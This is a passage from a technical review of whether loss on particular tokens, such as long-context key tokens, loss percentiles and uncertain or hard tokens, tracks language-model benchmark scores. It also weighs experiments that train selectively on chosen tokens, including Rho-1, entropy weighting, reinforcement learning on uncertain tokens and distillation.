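| 28,000 | 48 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Across all 15 prompt lengths, the correlation between accuracy and perplexity on the number was −0.91 for Yi-6B and −0.93 for a second model, CLEX-7B. For perplexity on the other tokens, the correlation was −0.74 for Yi-6B and −0.35 for CLEX-7B according to Fang and colleagues' published figures, although they write that there was almost none. A better reason to ignore those tokens is that their loss hardly changed, staying between 0.75 and 0.82 nats for Yi-6B while accuracy fell by half.

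Ordinary documents don't come with the answers marked, so the researchers needed a rule for finding similar tokens in them. They had a strong model, the evaluator, predict each token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from only about the last 4,000 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

log P(token | full text) − log P(token | recent text) > 2

log P(token | full text) > −2

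The first condition means that the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second means that the evaluator, given the full text, assigns the token a probability above 0.135 (a loss below 2 nats). Suppose a report introduces an official on page 2 and mentions the surname again on page 30. The surname is a key token if the evaluator gives it a probability of 0.02 from the recent pages and 0.60 from the whole report. If the distant text raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the increase is proportionally larger, but the rule excludes the token because it is still very hard to predict. On LongEval, the first measure alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6 per cent accuracy, and both measures together reached 98.2 per cent.

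Fang and colleagues then applied the rule to 50 long US government reports from the GovReport collection. For nine open models, they calculated perplexity on the key tokens only, a measure they call LongPPL. The table shows how LongPPL and other ways of choosing or weighting tokens correlated with scores on three long-document benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1.

| Tokens included | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
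|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phrases that had already occurred in the text | −0.44 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| All, weighted by how much distant text helps | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The researchers took the two thresholds from their LongEval analysis without tuning them on these correlations, and most other thresholds they tried also gave correlations stronger than −0.8. Replacing the 72-billion-parameter evaluator with an 8-billion-parameter one made almost no difference. However, the key tokens have to be the same for every model, because when each model chose its own, most of the models had nearly the same LongPPL.

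Key tokens are a small part of the text. Fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens in the reports met the first condition. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied both conditions to GovReport with the smaller evaluator, and 1.42 per cent of tokens qualified. With that evaluator, the best and worst of Fang and colleagues' nine models differed by 0.56 nats on key tokens. If key tokens made up 1.42 per cent of the text and loss on the other tokens stayed the same, that gap would change average loss by only 0.008 nats.

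The key tokens are a small, important part of the text, as the hard-text view predicts, but they are not especially hard. With the larger evaluator, all nine models had lower losses on key tokens (0.69 to 1.24 nats) than on the whole text (1.28 to 1.67 nats). The second condition makes this likely, since it removes tokens that a strong model cannot predict. The correlation with benchmark scores also depends on that condition, and almost disappeared when Fang and colleagues dropped it and kept the hardest tokens.

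The small number of models and their different tokenizers exaggerate the contrast with ordinary perplexity. With only nine models, a measured correlation of −0.90 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.6 and −0.98. The four models with the highest ordinary perplexity (two Qwen models, Phi-3 and Yi) have larger vocabularies than the other five, which raises their loss per token regardless of how well they process long documents.

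### Models trained on the same data

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) avoided the tokenizer problem in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then trained each on another 10 billion tokens of long documents. The models differed only in design details that also vary among well-known models, such as whether some layers use only nearby text.

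On HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and average loss predicted them poorly. Training loss at the end of the main training explained 29 per cent of the variation in scores, and training loss at the end of the long-document training explained only 6 per cent. Before the long-document training, the researchers also measured perplexity on 11 kinds of held-out text. Perplexity on WikiText explained the most variation, at 39 per cent, while perplexity on academic writing and code explained between 1 and 20 per cent. LongPPL, measured on the finished models, correlated closely with scores on both HELMET and RULER.

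This is better evidence for the key tokens than the original nine models provided, because neither the data nor the tokenizer can explain the result. The models' designs still differ, so it does not refute the claim that average loss is enough under fixed conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes another group's experiments, in which ordinary perplexity on GovReport did correlate with long-document scores among variants of a single base model.

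The loss on key tokens also changes in a regular way. Qiao and colleagues trained models at five sizes, with 109 combinations of model size, ordinary training and long-document training, and fitted

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B/S^β + G/D^δ + C

where N is the number of parameters, S is the number of tokens in ordinary training, D is the number in long-document training, and the other letters are fitted constants. Formulas fitted to the smaller models predicted the larger ones with an average error below 2 per cent. The constant C came out negative, which is impossible for a loss floor, so the formula must fail at some larger scale. As LongPPL fell over about 100 billion tokens of long-document training, the model's RULER score rose.

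A model can also have a low average loss and still fail completely on the answer. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama-2-7B on long arithmetic prompts after rescaling its position numbers, a common way to make a model accept longer text. At 16,384 tokens, the rescaling lowered perplexity from over 100 to 15.4. But perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16, worse than the 10 that picking one of the ten digits at random would have given.

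Distant text also helps predict other tokens. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the available context lowered the loss on more than 40 per cent of tokens in nearly every setting and raised it on a smaller share. The tests in question depend on the key tokens, which are the ones with large benefits.

The rule works less well outside long documents. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used LongPPL to compare styles of step-by-step reasoning, with the recent text shortened to 64 or 256 tokens. LongPPL's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) also found that LongPPL was noisy when there were few key tokens, with occasional jumps to extremely large values on documents with fewer than 10.

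### Decisive words and the rest of the sentence

Selecting tokens this way assumes that a model's success shows up in its loss on the tokens that hold the answer. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* tested a similar assumption on four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. In one task, the correct prompt labels one sentence as ambiguous and another as its unambiguous counterpart, and the incorrect prompt swaps the two sentences. A model is right if it gives the correct prompt lower perplexity. The researchers calculated how much of the token-by-token difference between the prompts fell on the pivotal words, which distinguish the two sentences.

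They first tried this on lists of nonsense words containing one real word, and most of the difference did fall on the real word. In the main tasks, the share of the difference that fell on the pivotal words did not correlate with accuracy. Models did well at matching pronouns to nouns even though the pivotal words accounted for at most half of the difference. Part of the rest fell on the full stop, which can happen when a model predicts that the sentence will continue.

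The simplest version of this measure ignores whether each difference favours the right answer, so random shifts on unimportant words reduce the pivotal words' share. But the figure of at most half comes from a second version, which accounts for which answer each difference favours. A model can therefore choose correctly with much of the evidence spread over words nobody would have marked as decisive. The tests use single short sentences, so they don't show how far this applies to benchmarks such as GSM8K, where a wrong number in the final answer is always marked wrong.

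### Moderately hard tokens

Hang and colleagues selected tokens by difficulty alone. They drew each model's starting parameters from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer. They set γ to 1 instead of the usual 0.5, which reduces the standard deviation from 0.022 to 0.0005 for a layer with 2,048 inputs.

They sorted 4 billion validation tokens into ten equal groups by the average of the two trained models' losses. Within each group, they calculated the relative gain in probability:

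gain = 2 × (p_small − p_standard) / (p_small + p_standard)

where p_small and p_standard are the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct token. Most tokens changed little or got slightly worse, and the gain peaked below the hardest group. In one example, a short derivation about a quadratic function, the tokens that improved included the derivative, the slope and the resulting critical point.

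The measure affects this pattern. If a token's loss falls by x nats, the formula gives a gain of 2 tanh(x/2), which is close to x for small changes but never exceeds 2. A tenfold rise in probability lowers loss by 2.3 nats but counts as a gain of only 1.64. Large changes are possible only on tokens where at least one model has a high loss, so the formula understates gains most on those tokens, and the hardest group might look different in nats. Easy tokens could hardly have shown a gain, because two models with an average loss of 0.05 nats on a token can differ by at most 0.1, so the informative result is that the gain shrank again among the hardest tokens.

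The link to task scores is weak. The model with smaller starting values gained 4.9 points on GSM8K, but it gained almost as much on HellaSwag (4.6 points) and on TriviaQA's factual questions (4.2 points), so the improvement was not specific to reasoning. Its average loss was also lower, so average loss was enough to identify the better model without sorting tokens. Two models are too few to show whether the gains on moderately hard tokens caused the higher scores. Testing that would take a group of models whose gains fell on different tokens.

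### Typical tokens in a fine-tuning experiment

The main evidence that typical tokens track task scores comes from Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails* (CE is cross-entropy). They summarised the losses on all tokens by percentiles instead of selecting tokens. Half of the tokens have a loss below the median, and only 5 per cent have a loss above the 95th percentile. A few extreme losses can raise the mean a lot but hardly affect the median.

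In their first experiment, they invented 120 facts about fictional places and people and wrote 30 questions about each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 20 of the questions about each fact and tested it on the other 10. After each of 12 passes through the training text, they measured the loss on the correct answers and the share of questions the model got wrong. The table shows the correlation between the two, which should be close to 1 for a good measure.

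| Summary of the losses | Wrong answers, most likely tokens | Wrong answers, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 90th percentile | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 95th percentile | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 99th percentile | −0.09 | −0.25 |

Average loss was lowest after the fourth pass and had risen by 60 per cent by the twelfth, but accuracy dropped by only about 3 percentage points. The extra loss came from a small number of answers. Nearly all of the 20 worst were to prompts with a blank to fill in, such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats ____", where the model put a question mark instead of the name. It answered correctly when the same facts were worded differently.

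In this experiment, mean loss failed to track task scores because an answer that is already wrong can become even less probable, which raises the loss without lowering the score any further. Unimportant text was not the cause, since every measured token belonged to an answer.

The median's high correlation with accuracy overstates its usefulness for choosing a checkpoint. Between the first pass and the fourth, the median fell while accuracy rose from 73 per cent to its peak of 87.7 per cent. From the fourth pass to the twelfth, the median stayed close to zero, falling only from 0.0009 to 0.0001 nats, which reflected how little accuracy changed. But accuracy got slightly worse over those passes, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest median would have taken the last one, with an accuracy of 84.8 per cent. The mean and the 95th percentile were both lowest at the fourth pass,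 so either would have led the developer to the most accurate checkpoint.

### Typical tokens in small story models

Guo and colleagues' second experiment used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. The teacher, trained on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories, had 34 million parameters, and the students had the same size and design. One student learned from all of the teacher's probabilities, and the others from only those of the 40, 15 or 5 most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. A larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then rated each model's continuations of 200 story openings on a scale of 1 to 5.

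| Model | Mean loss (nats) | Median loss (nats) | 95th percentile (nats) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student with the worst mean loss had the best median loss and the highest rating. It led the student trained on all tokens by 0.145 points before rounding, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. Its lead over the teacher could be due to chance. Across 15 checkpoints of these five models, the correlation with the rating was −0.94 for median loss and only −0.22 for mean loss.

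Rescaling may explain much of this, even if both models have learned the same things about stories. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.50 and its five most likely tokens, including "dog", a total of 0.80. The student then learns to give "dog" 0.625, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47 nats when "dog" comes next. Any token outside the five gets a target of zero, so the loss is very high when one occurs. In the top-5 student, 2.9 per cent of tokens had a loss above 10 nats, compared with 0.4 per cent in the teacher, and these tokens alone add at least 0.29 nats to the student's mean loss. They hardly affect the rating, because the researchers generated the stories by sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens. Giving more probability to the likeliest tokens also tends to make the text more coherent. Lowering the teacher's sampling temperature similarly makes likely tokens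 likelier, so rating its stories at several temperatures would show how much of the student's advantage comes from this alone.

As controls, Guo and colleagues also trained story models in the ordinary way, in two sizes and at three learning rates. Across 18 checkpoints, the mean and median loss each had a correlation of −0.98 with the rating. The two measures ranked 96 per cent of checkpoint pairs in the same order, compared with 51 per cent for the distilled models and their teacher, and 18 per cent in the fine-tuning experiment. Guo and colleagues suggest checking how often the two measures agree before relying on the mean. This takes almost no extra work because the losses on individual tokens are already available.

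A repeat with a different model design gave the same pattern, though with smaller differences in rating. A larger repeat used educational web pages, with students of 150 million parameters and a teacher of 355 million. The top-5 student again had a lower median loss than its teacher (2.39 nats against 2.46) and a much higher mean loss (4.20 against 3.25), but Guo and colleagues report only losses for this experiment. Their evidence on scores therefore comes from a fine-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters and from very small story models. Mean loss tracked scores in the only case of ordinary training they examined.

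### Comparing the results in nats

The disagreement is partly about labels, because tokens at the same percentile can be much harder to predict in one experiment than in another. In the fine-tuning experiment, most answer tokens soon had a loss near zero. The 95th percentile was between 1.0 and 1.5 nats from the fourth pass on, so the model gave such a token a probability of 23 to 36 per cent. In the story models at the end of training, the 95th percentile was between 5.6 and 7.8 nats, which means a probability below 0.4 per cent. This difference probably explains why the 95th percentile tracked recall in the fine-tuning experiment but had no useful relation to the ratings of the distilled models.

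Among the distilled models, the correlation with the rating was still −0.90 at the 75th percentile, but it weakened to −0.45 at the 85th and vanished at the 90th. About a third of the teacher's tokens had a loss above 1.5 nats, so tokens at the 75th percentile are already fairly hard. The correlation broke down somewhere between that percentile and a loss of about 5 nats. Fang and colleagues' cut-off of 2 nats for the evaluator and Hang and colleagues' smaller gains in the hardest group fit this pattern. All three studies found that the tokens with the highest loss are a poor guide, and none supports ignoring moderately hard ones.

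They differ on whether easy tokens matter. In the distilled models, even the 10th percentile of token loss had a correlation of −0.94 with the rating, although this loss was below 0.01 nats in the top-5 student. Raising the probability of an obvious word from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent cannot make a story noticeably better. Loss on these tokens tracked the rating because distillation changed easy and moderately hard predictions together, so a strong correlation is not enough to show which tokens a score depends on.

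A given percentile can also fall on different tokens in different models, so Guo and colleagues' results cannot show which predictions improved. Researchers could find out by using a separate reference model to group validation tokens by difficulty, as Fang and colleagues did for distant text, and comparing many models on the same groups. The 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues released would suit this test because they share their training data and tokenizer but have very different long-document scores.

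## Does training on hard tokens raise task scores?

Scores can correlate with the loss on certain tokens without depending on those tokens. Researchers test this more directly by giving some tokens more weight in training, or training on them alone, and comparing the scores with those from ordinary training. A higher score could still have other causes. The new method may use more computation, or a second model that chooses the tokens may bring in better data. A random subset of tokens might work just as well, and a gain in a small model may disappear in a larger one.

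### Choosing tokens by excess loss

Selective training of large language models goes back to *Rho-1*, which began by tracking the loss on individual tokens. The researchers continued training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by the line's slope.

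| Loss over the run | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| Fell by more than 0.2 nats | 26 |
| Changed little and stayed low | 51 |
| Rose by more than 0.2 nats | 12 |
| Changed little and stayed high | 11 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from about a quarter of the tokens. But this training adapted a general model to a new subject, and may differ from the late stages of ordinary training. The tokens that improved were also not necessarily hard to predict, since a drop in loss from 0.5 to 0.2 nats was enough to count as improvement.

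To choose tokens for training, the researchers first train a reference model on a small, carefully selected set of texts. The reference model then predicts every token of the main training text, which gives

excess loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

In each batch, the current model learns only from the tokens with the highest excess loss. These made up 60 per cent of the tokens for TinyLlama and 70 per cent for Mistral-7B, a larger open model. The other tokens still serve as context.

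High loss and high excess loss pick out different tokens. On a mathematics forum, a worked solution may appear next to users' join dates and post counts. Here is an example with invented losses:

| Token | Current model's loss (nats) | Reference model's loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum user's join date | 6.00 | 6.30 | −0.30 |
| The next step of a solution | 2.20 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
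| The end of a common word | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A rule based on loss alone would select the join date, which neither model can predict. Excess loss favours the solution step, because the reference model's lower loss shows that a model can learn to predict it. For much the same reason, Fang and colleagues' rule for key tokens leaves out tokens that a strong model cannot predict.

The charts in *Rho-1* show that the selected tokens were easier, with an average loss of about 0.9 nats, compared with about 3.5 for the rest. Selective training widened this gap by raising the loss on the tokens it left out, but the gap was already more than a nat at the start. *Rho-1* therefore tests training on learnable tokens, and its method tends to leave out the hardest ones.

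### What the reference model contributes

The gains over ordinary training on the same text were large. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Tokens used | GSM8K | MATH | Mean of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | All | 6.4 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| TinyLlama | Selected | 29.8 | 14.0 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B | All | 42.9 | 22.2 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Selected | 66.9 | 31.0 | 66.2 |

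Selective training used more computation than ordinary training. *Rho-1* counts only 9 billion training tokens for the selective TinyLlama run, but the model processed all 15 billion. The researchers also had to train the reference model, with three passes over half a billion tokens, and run it on the whole training text. If predicting a text takes a third as much computation as training on it, as is usually estimated, these two steps add about 40 per cent. But the extra computation cannot explain the gains, because selective training reached the accuracy of ordinary training five to ten times as fast.

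The reference model's training data are a more serious problem. They were mathematical, partly written by GPT models, and included MetaMath, a set of problems adapted from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The reference model therefore favoured text that resembled the benchmarks, and most of the tokens it selected concerned mathematics. The ordinary model had no access to these data, even indirectly, so a fairer comparison would have added the same half billion tokens to its training text.

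One experiment in *Rho-1* removed this advantage by training the reference model on OpenWebMath itself. The researchers then dropped the tokens on which the reference model had the highest loss. The table shows TinyLlama's mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Share of tokens kept (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 21.5 |
| 90 | 23.4 |
| 80 | 23.4 |
| 70 | 23.9 |
| 60 | 23.0 |
| 50 | 20.7 |

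Dropping the hardest tenth of tokens produced most of the gain, while dropping half hurt performance. The best of 21 selection rules, which also dropped tokens where the reference model was uncertain, scored 24.8 per cent, a gain of 3.3 points. On a larger collection of mathematical text, the same rule raised the score by 1.8 points. With the curated reference data, the gain on the same six benchmarks was 22.6 points, so most of the benefit depended on those data, and the small remainder came from leaving out hard tokens.

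The advantage also shrank after the researchers fine-tuned both models on 69,000 good worked solutions to mathematical problems, many of which used computer code. The selectively trained models then led by 6.2 points at 1.1 billion parameters and 2.7 points at 7 billion, compared with 16.5 and 10.4 before fine-tuning, though some of the benchmarks differed.

In a broader test, the researchers trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, using a reference model trained on instructions and answers. Selective training raised the mean score on 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points. The gains were again very uneven, with 28 points on GSM8K and only 1.4 on HellaSwag.

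*Rho-1* also suggests that learning the unselected tokens may harm task performance, because accuracy rose as the loss on those tokens rose. But the evidence comes from five checkpoints of a run in which the training method pushed the losses on selected and unselected tokens in opposite directions. The same pattern would appear if the unselected tokens had no effect on accuracy.

### Giving uncertain tokens more weight

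Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, changed the weights of tokens without using a reference model. Their training loss for each token is

(1 + H)^γ × (−log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, H is the entropy of its whole prediction in nats, and γ sets the strength of the weighting. At γ = 0, this is the ordinary loss. At γ = 1, a token where the entropy is 2 nats gets three times the weight of one where the model is certain.

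Su and colleagues compared weighting by entropy with focal loss, an older method from image recognition. Focal loss weights each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so tokens with high loss count more. Su and colleagues object that several words could follow "I like playing", so a low probability for "basketball" need not be a mistake. Weighting by entropy only partly avoids this problem, because entropy is also high when many continuations are plausible. They acknowledge that noisy text could receive too much weight.

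They trained models at three sizes on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text, with γ set to 1 for both methods. The table shows the gain over ordinary training in the mean score on eight common-sense benchmarks, averaged over prompts with zero, one and five worked examples.

| Parameters | Focal loss (points) | Entropy weighting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 468 million | 0.5 | 1.1 |
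| 1.2 billion | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Focal loss, the method closest to simply training on hard tokens, did not help the largest model. Most of its gain at 1.2 billion parameters came from BoolQ, where the model scored about 62 per cent, roughly what it would get by answering "yes" to every question.

Su and colleagues also measured how entropy weighting affected the 6.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on held-out text. The last column shows the differences converted to nats.

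| γ | Perplexity | Change in average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.473 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.467 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 5.492 | +0.003 |
| 2 | 5.608 | +0.024 |
| 5 | 6.317 | +0.143 |

The benchmark runs used γ = 1, so the model with higher scores had slightly higher average loss. Its perplexity rose a little on the most common tokens, which make up 80 per cent of the text, and fell noticeably on the rarer ones. The hard-text view predicts this combination. The mean score rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points, depending on the number of examples in the prompt, whereas on the RedPajama curve, at a loss of 2.5, the rise in average loss would lower scores by about 0.1 points. After training on another 100 billion tokens, the gain was 0.3 to 1.3 points.

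This is the best evidence for the view among studies that trained on ordinary text, because the models processed the same amount of text and no other model supplied better data. But the effect is small, and Su and colleagues compared single runs at each size. Nishida and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores can vary by several points between checkpoints. About half of the total gain at 6.7 billion parameters came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 1.4 to 3.6 points, perhaps because many of its answers are rare names. On MMLU, both models scored between 29 and 30 per cent, not far above chance.

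Wang and colleagues' 11 per cent speed-up from reweighting by learning time does not add to this evidence, because it concerned only validation loss.

### Giving distinctive words more weight

A developer can also set the weights from word counts, without asking whether a model finds the words difficult. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, borrowed a formula from search engines:

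weight ∝ tf × [ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1]

Here tf is the number of times the token occurs in its passage, N is the number of recent passages, and df is the number of those passages that contain the token. The researchers scale the weights to average 1, so the total weight stays the same.

The formula is meant to favour distinctive words over common ones, but it can give a common word more weight. Suppose there are 128 passages. A name that occurs only once in all of them gets a weight of 5.2 before scaling. The word "the" occurs in every passage, so its bracketed term is 1, but in a passage where it appears 12 times, its weight before scaling is 12.

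The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, one of them in two ways. The method's main benefit was less memorisation. To measure this, they planted repeated passages in the training text and recorded the longest stretch that each model reproduced word for word. The average length fell by 14 per cent when they trained only a small set of added parameters, and by 58 per cent when they trained all the parameters of a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

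Task scores did not improve. On SQuAD, which asks models to find answers in a passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Summaries were about equally good with both methods. The extra computation was less than 3 per cent. The study shows that changing the weights can alter what a model memorises without raising its scores. But it is a weak test of the hard-text view, because it covers only fine-tuning and its weights do not separate hard tokens from easy ones.

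### Reinforcement learning on uncertain tokens

Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so its results do not directly show which part of the average loss matters. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks whether they are right. The algorithm calculates

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely. If two of eight answers are right, every token in a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one −0.58. The algorithm does not know which tokens made the difference.

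*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* tested whether this kind of training works with only the uncertain tokens. In reasoning by Qwen3-8B, about half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.67. Many of the most uncertain tokens were words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where an argument can take a new direction. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using either all tokens or only the most uncertain 20 per cent in each batch.

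| Parameters | Tokens used | Mean of six benchmarks (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | All | 53.7 | 25.4 | 4,022 |
| 8 billion | Most uncertain 20% | 54.2 | 26.3 | 5,508 |
| 14 billion | All | 61.4 | 38.1 | 4,752 |
| 14 billion | Most uncertain 20% | 64.4 | 42.9 | 7,628 |
| 32 billion | All | 66.6 | 45.6 | 5,849 |
| 32 billion | Most uncertain 20% | 70.7 | 56.7 | 7,227 |

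Training on only the most uncertain 20 per cent of tokens maintained the 8-billion-parameter model's performance and improved that of the larger models. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80 per cent made it much worse, so the uncertain tokens contribute something to training that the others don't.

The models trained on uncertain tokens wrote answers 24 to 61 per cent longer than the comparison models did, so they used more computation and had more room for working. When the researchers raised the length limit and continued training the largest model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5 to 68.1 per cent. Some of the original gain may therefore come from longer answers.

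The main comparison also lacks a control trained on a random 20 per cent of tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this control for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its test conditions differ from those of *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, so the scores in this table, given in per cent, can be compared only with each other.

| Tokens used | AIME | MATH | Mean of four benchmarks |
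|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 71.8 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 70.9 | 33.70 |
| Most uncertain only | 1.8 | 74.4 | 34.35 |

The differences in the mean are within the variation between repeated runs. Training on a random fifth of the tokens works because the average update is, apart from noise, the same as the average over all tokens. The random fifth also contains some uncertain tokens, which explains why it works better than training only on the confident ones. Keeping performance with only the most uncertain 20 per cent of tokens is therefore weak evidence that those tokens are special. The gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters are stronger evidence, but Li, Wu and colleagues ran the random control only at 8 billion, where *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found the smallest gain.

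Uncertainty may also be the wrong property to select for. Li, Wu and colleagues ranked tokens by attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. Attention entropy correlated only weakly with uncertainty about the next token (−0.19). Training on the fifth of tokens with the most widely spread attention failed in five of eight runs. The best results came from keeping every token and changing how much weight each received during training. The mean score rose to 37.2 per cent when the researchers first favoured tokens with concentrated attention and later those with widely spread attention, while the reverse order reached 36.9.

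### Confident mistakes

A model can also be confident and wrong, and a rule that selects uncertain tokens will miss such mistakes. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied confident mistakes in *TIP*, using a form of distillation where a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives its probabilities for every token. The loss on a token measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Each token has its own target, unlike in reinforcement learning, so researchers can measure this disagreement separately from the student's uncertainty.

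A teacher model's disagreement is a useful sign that the student model has made an error, but it doesn't prove it. In one example, the student added 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4 and wrote 190. After "19", the student gave the final "0" a probability of 91 per cent, while the teacher gave "6" a higher probability than "0". The correct sum is 200, so the teacher's answer of 196 would also have been wrong.

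The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, in per cent. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Tokens used | Share of tokens | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 76.7 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| Mostly uncertain | 50 | 78.6 | 23.8 | 20.7 |
| Mostly uncertain | 10 | 70.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 |
| Highest loss | 50 | 76.3 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
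| Highest loss | 10 | 74.3 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| Confident, but the teacher disagrees | 10 | 76.1 | 21.5 | 17.1 |
| Uncertain or the teacher disagrees | 50 | 79.1 | 25.7 | 21.9 |

Training on the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest loss gave lower scores on all three tests than training on all tokens. Training on the same number of tokens where the student was confident but the teacher disagreed worked better, and nearly matched full training on two of the tests. The tokens with the highest loss were therefore not the most useful, and neither were those chosen by uncertainty alone. The best rule combined uncertainty and disagreement, but it kept half of the tokens rather than 10 per cent.

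The confident disagreements were more useful in a travel-planning task, where one wrong booking can ruin a plan. Training a small student on 20 per cent of the tokens, chosen for confident disagreement, raised its score from 11.7 to 12.6 per cent with one teacher and from 12.8 to 13.6 per cent with a larger one.

Xu and colleagues used the same teacher for every selection rule, so better data cannot explain the differences between the rules. They did not test a random subset of tokens, which might also have scored nearly as well as training on all tokens. But the choice of tokens did matter, because training on the half that their combined rule ranked lowest reduced the MATH-500 score to 72.3 per cent.

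### How well the experiments isolate the choice of tokens

The table compares the main experiments on the four points that could change their interpretation.

| Experiment | Equal computation? | Better data through another model? | Largest model trained | Random subset in the main comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rho-1*, curated reference data | No, about 40% more | Yes | 7 billion | No |
| *Rho-1*, reference trained on the same text | No, more than double | No | 1.1 billion | No |
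| Su and colleagues, entropy weights | Nearly | No | 6.7 billion | No |
| Li and colleagues, word-count weights | Nearly | No | 13 billion, fine-tuning only | No |
| *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* | No, longer answers | No | 32 billion | No |
| Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Same number of steps | No | 8 billion in the random test | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, distillation | Same training settings | Same teacher throughout | 8 billion | No |

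The most useful control to add differs between experiments. In *Rho-1*, training on a random 60 per cent of tokens is unlikely to explain a 16-point gain, but adding the curated data to ordinary training might. The entropy-weighting results need several runs at each model size to show whether gains of about one point are real. For reinforcement learning, the decisive test would train a 32-billion-parameter model on a random fifth of the tokens and keep answer lengths the same.
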